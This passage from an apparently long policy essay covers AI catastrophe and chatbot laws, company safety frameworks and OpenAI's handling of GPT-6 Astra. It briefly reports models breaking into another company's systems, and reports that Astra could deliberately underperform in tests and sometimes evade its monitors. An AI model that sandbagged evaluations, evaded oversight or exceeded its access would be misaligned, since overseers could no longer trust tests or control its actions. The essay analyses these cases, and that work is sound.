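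He then asked three scholars to lead a group of experts. One was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that legislators can rely on tests, simulations and the history of other industries as well as on harm that has already occurred. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. It describes how tobacco and oil companies knew of dangers that the public did not, and recommends making AI developers disclose more. It expresses uncertainty about whether those who warn of the most extreme risks are right.

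Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but describes likelihood only in words. An expert who put a risk at 1% and another who put it at 10% could both call it foreseeable and material, so legislators didn't have to choose between those estimates before voting.

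New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill covered harm amounting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that dropped this ban, brought the law close to California's and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

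| Measure | Outcome | Strictest duty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, chatbots | Signed October 2025 | Have a protocol against suicide content |
| AB 1064, chatbots | Vetoed October 2025 | Keep companion chatbots from children unless harm is not foreseeable |
| GUARD Act, chatbots | Passed committee 22–0; awaiting a Senate vote in late June 2026 | Ban AI companions for minors |
| SB 1047, catastrophe | Vetoed September 2024 | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
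| SB 53, catastrophe | Signed September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, catastrophe | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315, catastrophe | Signed July 2026 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |

### Did the stories win?

The chatbot laws seem to have come faster. Newsom signed SB 243 less than a year after Garcia's lawsuit, whereas 28 months passed between the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and SB 53. New York had already regulated companion chatbots earlier in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. But the comparison depends on the starting date. The press reported the Belgian father's death in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement,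 and California took over 30 months from then to act. An American legislator might reasonably care more about a child in Florida than a man in Belgium. If so, a story alone was not enough, because it mattered who the victim was and where he lived.

The margins of support don't clearly favour stories either. In the California Senate, 92% of those voting supported SB 243 (33 of 36), compared with 78% for SB 53 (29 of 37). But the New York Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed it by 119 to 22, although nobody could name a person killed by an AI catastrophe.

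Having victims did not lead to stricter laws either. In both fields, Newsom vetoed the demanding bill and signed a mild one. SB 243 lets injured families sue, which SB 53 does not, but SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Illinois law on catastrophic risk is the only one in the table that requires outside audits. California's legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 243 while Raine's death was still in the news.

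Other differences between the two kinds of law could also explain these results, regardless of the evidence. A law on catastrophes applies to a handful of very large companies, many of which already publish safety frameworks. Chatbot laws affect many more products and can expose companies to lawsuits from millions of users, so companies may resist them harder. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* says that Google proposes a new regulator for the most advanced AI but would leave more familiar harms largely to existing law. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products.

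Other differences make chatbot laws easier to pass. Legislators already accept that the state should protect children from dangerous products, and at the hearing they compared chatbots with cars that have faulty brakes. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, mentioned that her children were 15 and 16. Few legislators have comparable experience of a model escaping its developer's control. If a bill on catastrophic risk struggles, that may be because it needs new institutions and people have to imagine something unfamiliar. A good story would remove only part of that difficulty.

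The strongest evidence against the idea that stories sway decision makers more than numbers do is the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on social media. Bereaved parents campaigned for it, and it passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but it never passed the House. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told the 2025 hearing that he had testified to the same committee two years earlier and had seen little federal action since. Stories can apparently make lawmakers very reluctant to vote against a bill without getting congressional leaders to schedule a vote on it.

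Congress could still undo the state laws on both subjects. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft in September 2026 would have overridden state AI laws.

### Making law from single cases

Critics of the chatbot laws think shocking cases lead legislators to write poorly targeted bills. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against "moral panic". She argues that many of the nearly 100 state bills copy ideas that failed for social media, such as age checks and blanket bans. She prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objects that a ban would also take companions away from children who use them as tutors or coaches. EFF, a digital rights group, says the GUARD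 Act's definitions could cover customer service bots and search summaries.

The two deaths show how a single case can mislead. Setzer was attached to a fictional character on a service made for that purpose, so his case alone suggests a law about companion chatbots. Raine was using a general assistant, which he had started using as a study aid. Industry groups wanted California to exclude general-purpose models from SB 243, arguing that users were less likely to mistake them for people. With that exclusion, the law would have covered the kind of chatbot Setzer used but not the kind Raine used. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human addresses only one of the faults the parents described, and the rule about suicide content is more central to both cases.

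A ban is where the missing rate of harm matters most. Suppose a companion chatbot is worth $50 a year to a teenager, and a government would spend $10 million to prevent one death. If a ban removed the whole risk, it would be worthwhile only when the yearly chance that a chatbot causes a user's death was above

$50 ÷ $10,000,000 = 1 in 200,000.

If a warning message caused each user annoyance worth 50 cents and removed a tenth of the risk of death, it would be worthwhile whenever that risk was above 1 in 2 million. A senator who thinks the risk is 1 in a million should therefore support the message and oppose the ban. Counting nonfatal injuries too would lower both cut-offs, but the choice would still depend on a rate that neither the bill nor its sponsors' statements include.

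The best reply to the critics is that a case can reveal a fault long before statistics do. Suppose 10 million teenagers use chatbots, and 7 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. About 700 users would then die each year even if chatbots were harmless, just as some elderly Americans would have died soon after their 1976 flu shots anyway. If chatbots raised the risk by 5%, there would be 35 more deaths a year. But the total varies by about √700 ≈ 26 from year to year by chance alone, so 35 extra deaths could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

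Unlike the relatives in 1976, the families had a written record of what the product had done. The record shows that a product responded dangerously to a child in distress, which a company can fix without knowing how common the problem is. It can't prove that a boy would otherwise have lived, and lawyers choose which messages to quote. Doe's testimony similarly exposed a legal fault, the $100 cap, which no survey of chatbot use would have revealed. In November 2026 Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing such cases into arbitration. Their hearing on the bill was about the gaming platform Roblox, so Doe's case was at most one of several behind the bill.

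Common Sense Media's tests show how researchers can turn a case into a useful number. After a case reveals what can go wrong, researchers can pose as teenagers in distress, count how often a chatbot fails, and repeat the test after the company says it has fixed the problem. These tests give informative results without anyone having to die. Developers test for catastrophic risks in much the same way when they check whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but they have to imagine the first case.

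From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. A high count could mean that many users are in distress or that the company is good at noticing distress, so legislators will still not know how many children chatbots harm.

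## How AI companies use risk estimates in their own decisions

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI companies to have safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards that different test results call for. Neither law sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, so each company decides how much risk to run. Several company heads have put the risk at 10 to 25%, but when training and releasing models, their companies rely mostly on tests of what a model can do and on staff judgement rather than on such estimates.

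### What triggers stronger safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out in detail how a test result leads to a decision. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for capabilities that would significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, for capabilities that would create an unprecedented danger. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs such safeguards even during development.

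The thresholds describe what a model can do, sometimes quite precisely. For example, a model has Critical self-improvement capability if it lets researchers produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time they needed in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's staff run automated tests with pass marks they set in advance, and may follow these with longer studies by outside experts. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, not just whether the model reached the pass mark, and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

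Likelihood plays only a small part in deciding which dangers the framework covers. A danger must be "plausible", meaning that someone can identify a causal path from the model to severe harm. A path with a one-in-a-million chance could qualify. OpenAI's threat models, which describe who or what could cause the harm and by what steps, are closer to narratives than to probability estimates.

Other companies' frameworks have a similar structure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists capability thresholds among the features that twelve developers' policies share. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also based on capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) says that its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", but the company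 makes these determinations itself. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the latest changes but criticises the reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original 2023 policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new version's main design principle and says the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on.

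Under the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, and outsiders review some of them. According to Anthropic's change log, the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request such a review since April. A Risk Report is closer to what advocates of numerical estimates want, because it assesses the danger itself and not only the model's abilities. But a company that weighs everything together has more room to reach the answer it prefers than one that has promised to stop at a particular point.

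### "Very low" and "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI defines severe harm numerically, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it describes likelihood in words, as California's legislators did in SB 53. Two members of its Safety Advisory Group could agree that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk when one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after the current version, approves of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

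Anthropic's reports also describe risk in words. Its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and calls this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy is about 100 pages long and considers several kinds of catastrophe, taking into account the models' abilities and the company's safeguards. This evidence lets a reader check the reasoning much better than a bare percentage would, but the reader still can't tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million.

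The difference matters because companies assess one model at a time. Suppose each new model has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, which many people would call very low, and that the industry releases six such models a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is

1 − 0.998⁶⁰ ≈ 11%.

At 0.002% per model, the combined risk would be about 0.1%. An Anthropic employee could therefore accept that the risk from each model is very low and still agree with Evan Hubinger that the chance of extinction within a decade is over 10%. The report's wording fits both cases, but a company should presumably behave quite differently in each.

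### From test results to the release of Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of a company changing its plans because of a danger. The company described its decisions as it made them, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Those decisions began with the Hugging Face hack, in which Astra took no part.

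| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| After the July hack | Its models had broken into another company's systems | Paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models |
| 7 August | Astra might have Critical cyber capability | Began monitoring all use of Astra with tools |
| 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place | Restarted a large training run |
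| 1–3 September | Further tests and expert assessments put Astra at Critical | Rated it Critical, judged the safeguards sufficient and released it |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra was also at Critical | Launched it with that rating |

Neither of these accounts gives a probability that Astra will cause severe harm, and neither does OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary published at Astra's release. OpenAI's leaders may have discussed such figures in private, but in public they attributed the slowdown to an incident, a test result and rapid progress in their own research.

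OpenAI also reported that the slowdown brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A slowdown with these consequences is much better evidence of a changed decision than a legislator's speech, although the account of them comes from OpenAI itself. The hack had embarrassed OpenAI, which might have slowed down partly to protect its reputation.

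The figures that OpenAI did publish measure how models behave in tests. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

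1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

OpenAI's other safeguards include systems that detect harmful requests and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. To get from a refusal rate to a probability of catastrophe, someone would have to estimate how well all the safeguards work together, how many attackers will try, and how much damage a successful one would do.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published outside evidence of Astra's abilities. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. AISI said this supported OpenAI's Critical rating, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards,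 the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what the models can do under those conditions, but it is only weak evidence of what an ordinary user could get them to do.

A test like this can be repeated to measure how often a model succeeds, which is its great advantage over an estimate of extinction risk. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that only about 5% of the time (0.78¹²), so the true rate on this network is probably higher.

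OpenAI can release a model rated Critical, but it must halt development until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. Those safeguards must then sufficiently minimise the risk during development and before release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before its launch, and OpenAI launched it with the Critical rating, so the published result confirmed a rating the company had already given.

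It is arguable how strictly OpenAI followed its rule in the summer. On 7 August it could not rule out Critical capability, yet it continued some training of Astra under tighter controls. It gave Astra that rating on 1 September, by which time it considered the safeguards ready. If the rule applies only once the company has reached a conclusion, OpenAI kept to it. On that reading, though, OpenAI has some control over when the rule applies, because it decides when to reach the conclusion.

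Judgement can also lead to a more cautious rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model, reports that Astra solved 39% of the company's hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but that neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Someone who wanted to rate Astra below Critical could have cited that last result.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards at each stage from research to public release, such as containing models in isolated environments and monitoring their behaviour.

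### Numerical limits on risk

Other dangerous industries put numbers on acceptable risk. Aviation regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance defines as no more than about one chance in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is one chance in 10,000 per year. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one such accident a century on average.

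*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, considers whether AI companies should use risk thresholds. A threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

Suppose a regulator lets a model add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills a thousand people. If 20 groups a year try to use the model for such an attack and safeguards stop 90% of them, two groups get through, so each can have at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. If the safeguards stop 99%, an average of 0.2 groups get through each year, and the limit rises to 1 in 2,000. The company would then work out which test results suggest that a group using the model has a chance of success above the limit, and use those results as its capability threshold. A company with better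 safeguards would have a higher threshold.

Later work fills in parts of this procedure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies first state how much risk they will tolerate and then use that limit to derive pairs of thresholds. One threshold in each pair is a test result that signals danger, and the other is how well the safeguards must work once a model reaches that result. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which experts used models' results on hacking tasks to estimate probabilities of harm. The paper describes the method as promising but in need of improvement.

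The main objection is that the estimates are too unreliable. In the example, nobody knows whether two groups a year would try such an attack or 200, and the estimated risk rises and falls in proportion. Aviation engineers, by contrast, have decades of failure records. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Even this kind of calculation can be badly wrong, because a single event can disable all three systems, as happened in 1989 when an engine on a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa.

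AI safeguards could have a common weakness too. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and could sometimes evade the monitors that check its work. If a model did both without being told to, the tests and the monitoring would fail together, and multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly underestimate the chance of this. A company that calculates its own risk also has an incentive to choose assumptions that keep the result below the limit.

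Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept that the estimates are unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. Staff making that decision would check a test result that outsiders can repeat, instead of arguing about whether the risk is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000.

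This seems a sensible compromise. Errors in the estimate will still affect where the company sets the capability threshold, but it would make the estimate before a finished model and its revenue were at stake. A company that refuses to use numbers still has to judge the risk, because whoever sets a capability threshold has to believe that the risk just below it is acceptable. Colleagues can challenge that belief more easily if they know roughly how large that person thinks the risk is. Capability tests can also be unreliable, as Astra's ability to underperform undetected shows.

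Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the part on safety must estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk from their most capable models. They may do this in words or numbers, and the code's examples range from a rating such as "moderate" to a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. For the main risks, they must also define measurable tiers based on what models can do and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They can add estimates of risk to these tiers, but the code does not set a maximum acceptable probability.

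OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the code and California's law. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so the code has probably changed what the company writes down more than what triggers its safeguards.

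### Why people with high estimates keep building

Hubinger still works at Anthropic despite his estimate, but Jacob Coxon, whose warning Hubinger endorsed, resigned. Their colleague Samuel Marks suggested why AI developers continue despite believing that their technology could cause extinction. He cited "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing less responsible developers, who would abuse the technology or build it less safely, the news site Common Dreams reported.

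The argument about rivals can be sound, and if it is, a high probability of catastrophe doesn't settle whether a company should stop. Suppose an employee thinks the risk is 10% if her company builds a powerful system, and 15% if it stops and a less careful rival builds one instead. If nobody builds the system, there is no risk. Let *s* be the chance that a rival goes ahead after her company stops. Considering only the risk, she should want her company to continue if

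10% < *s* × 15%,

which means if *s* is above about 67%. Now suppose she thinks both risks are a tenth as large, 1% and 1.5%. The cut-off for *s* is still 67%. Two people can therefore disagree tenfold about the danger and agree about what the company should do, or agree about the danger and disagree about the company. The size of the risk matters again once she counts the benefits of the technology, because a small risk might be worth taking for their sake even if no rival would go ahead.

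An individual employee faces a different choice, because one person leaving barely affects whether the company builds the system. Coxon worked on giving models their basic abilities, while Hubinger's job is to make them safe. Both could reasonably base the choice on their own work, and think the same danger gave Coxon a reason to leave and Hubinger a reason to stay. Coxon's resignation also drew more attention to the risk than he could have by staying.

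However, the argument about rivals is easy to abuse. Every company can claim that its competitors are less careful, and they can't all be right. A company that stays in the race may also make the others hurry. If the employee's company, by continuing, leads rivals to cut back their safety tests and so raises the risk to 16%, she should want it to stop even if a rival is certain to go ahead. Marks also mentioned commercial incentives, and people who own shares in an AI company have a strong motive to overlook this possibility. Their motive is a reason to examine the argument more carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

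In September 2026, some company heads asked for a rule that would bind every company. An official deciding on such a rule can't use the companies' reasoning, because the rule would change what their rivals do. She needs to compare the risk if everyone continues with the risk if everyone slows down, so the size of the danger matters much more to her decision than to theirs.

Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm what the rival has done, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but the least careful developer can still influence how careful OpenAI has to be. Anthropic's policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

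Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must also judge that doing so would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk" of severe harm. Its staff therefore have to compare the risk with and without the change, and a single p(doom) doesn't provide that comparison. The framework doesn't give a figure for "meaningfully". If five companies each added one percentage point to the risk and considered that too little to matter, they would add five percentage points in total.
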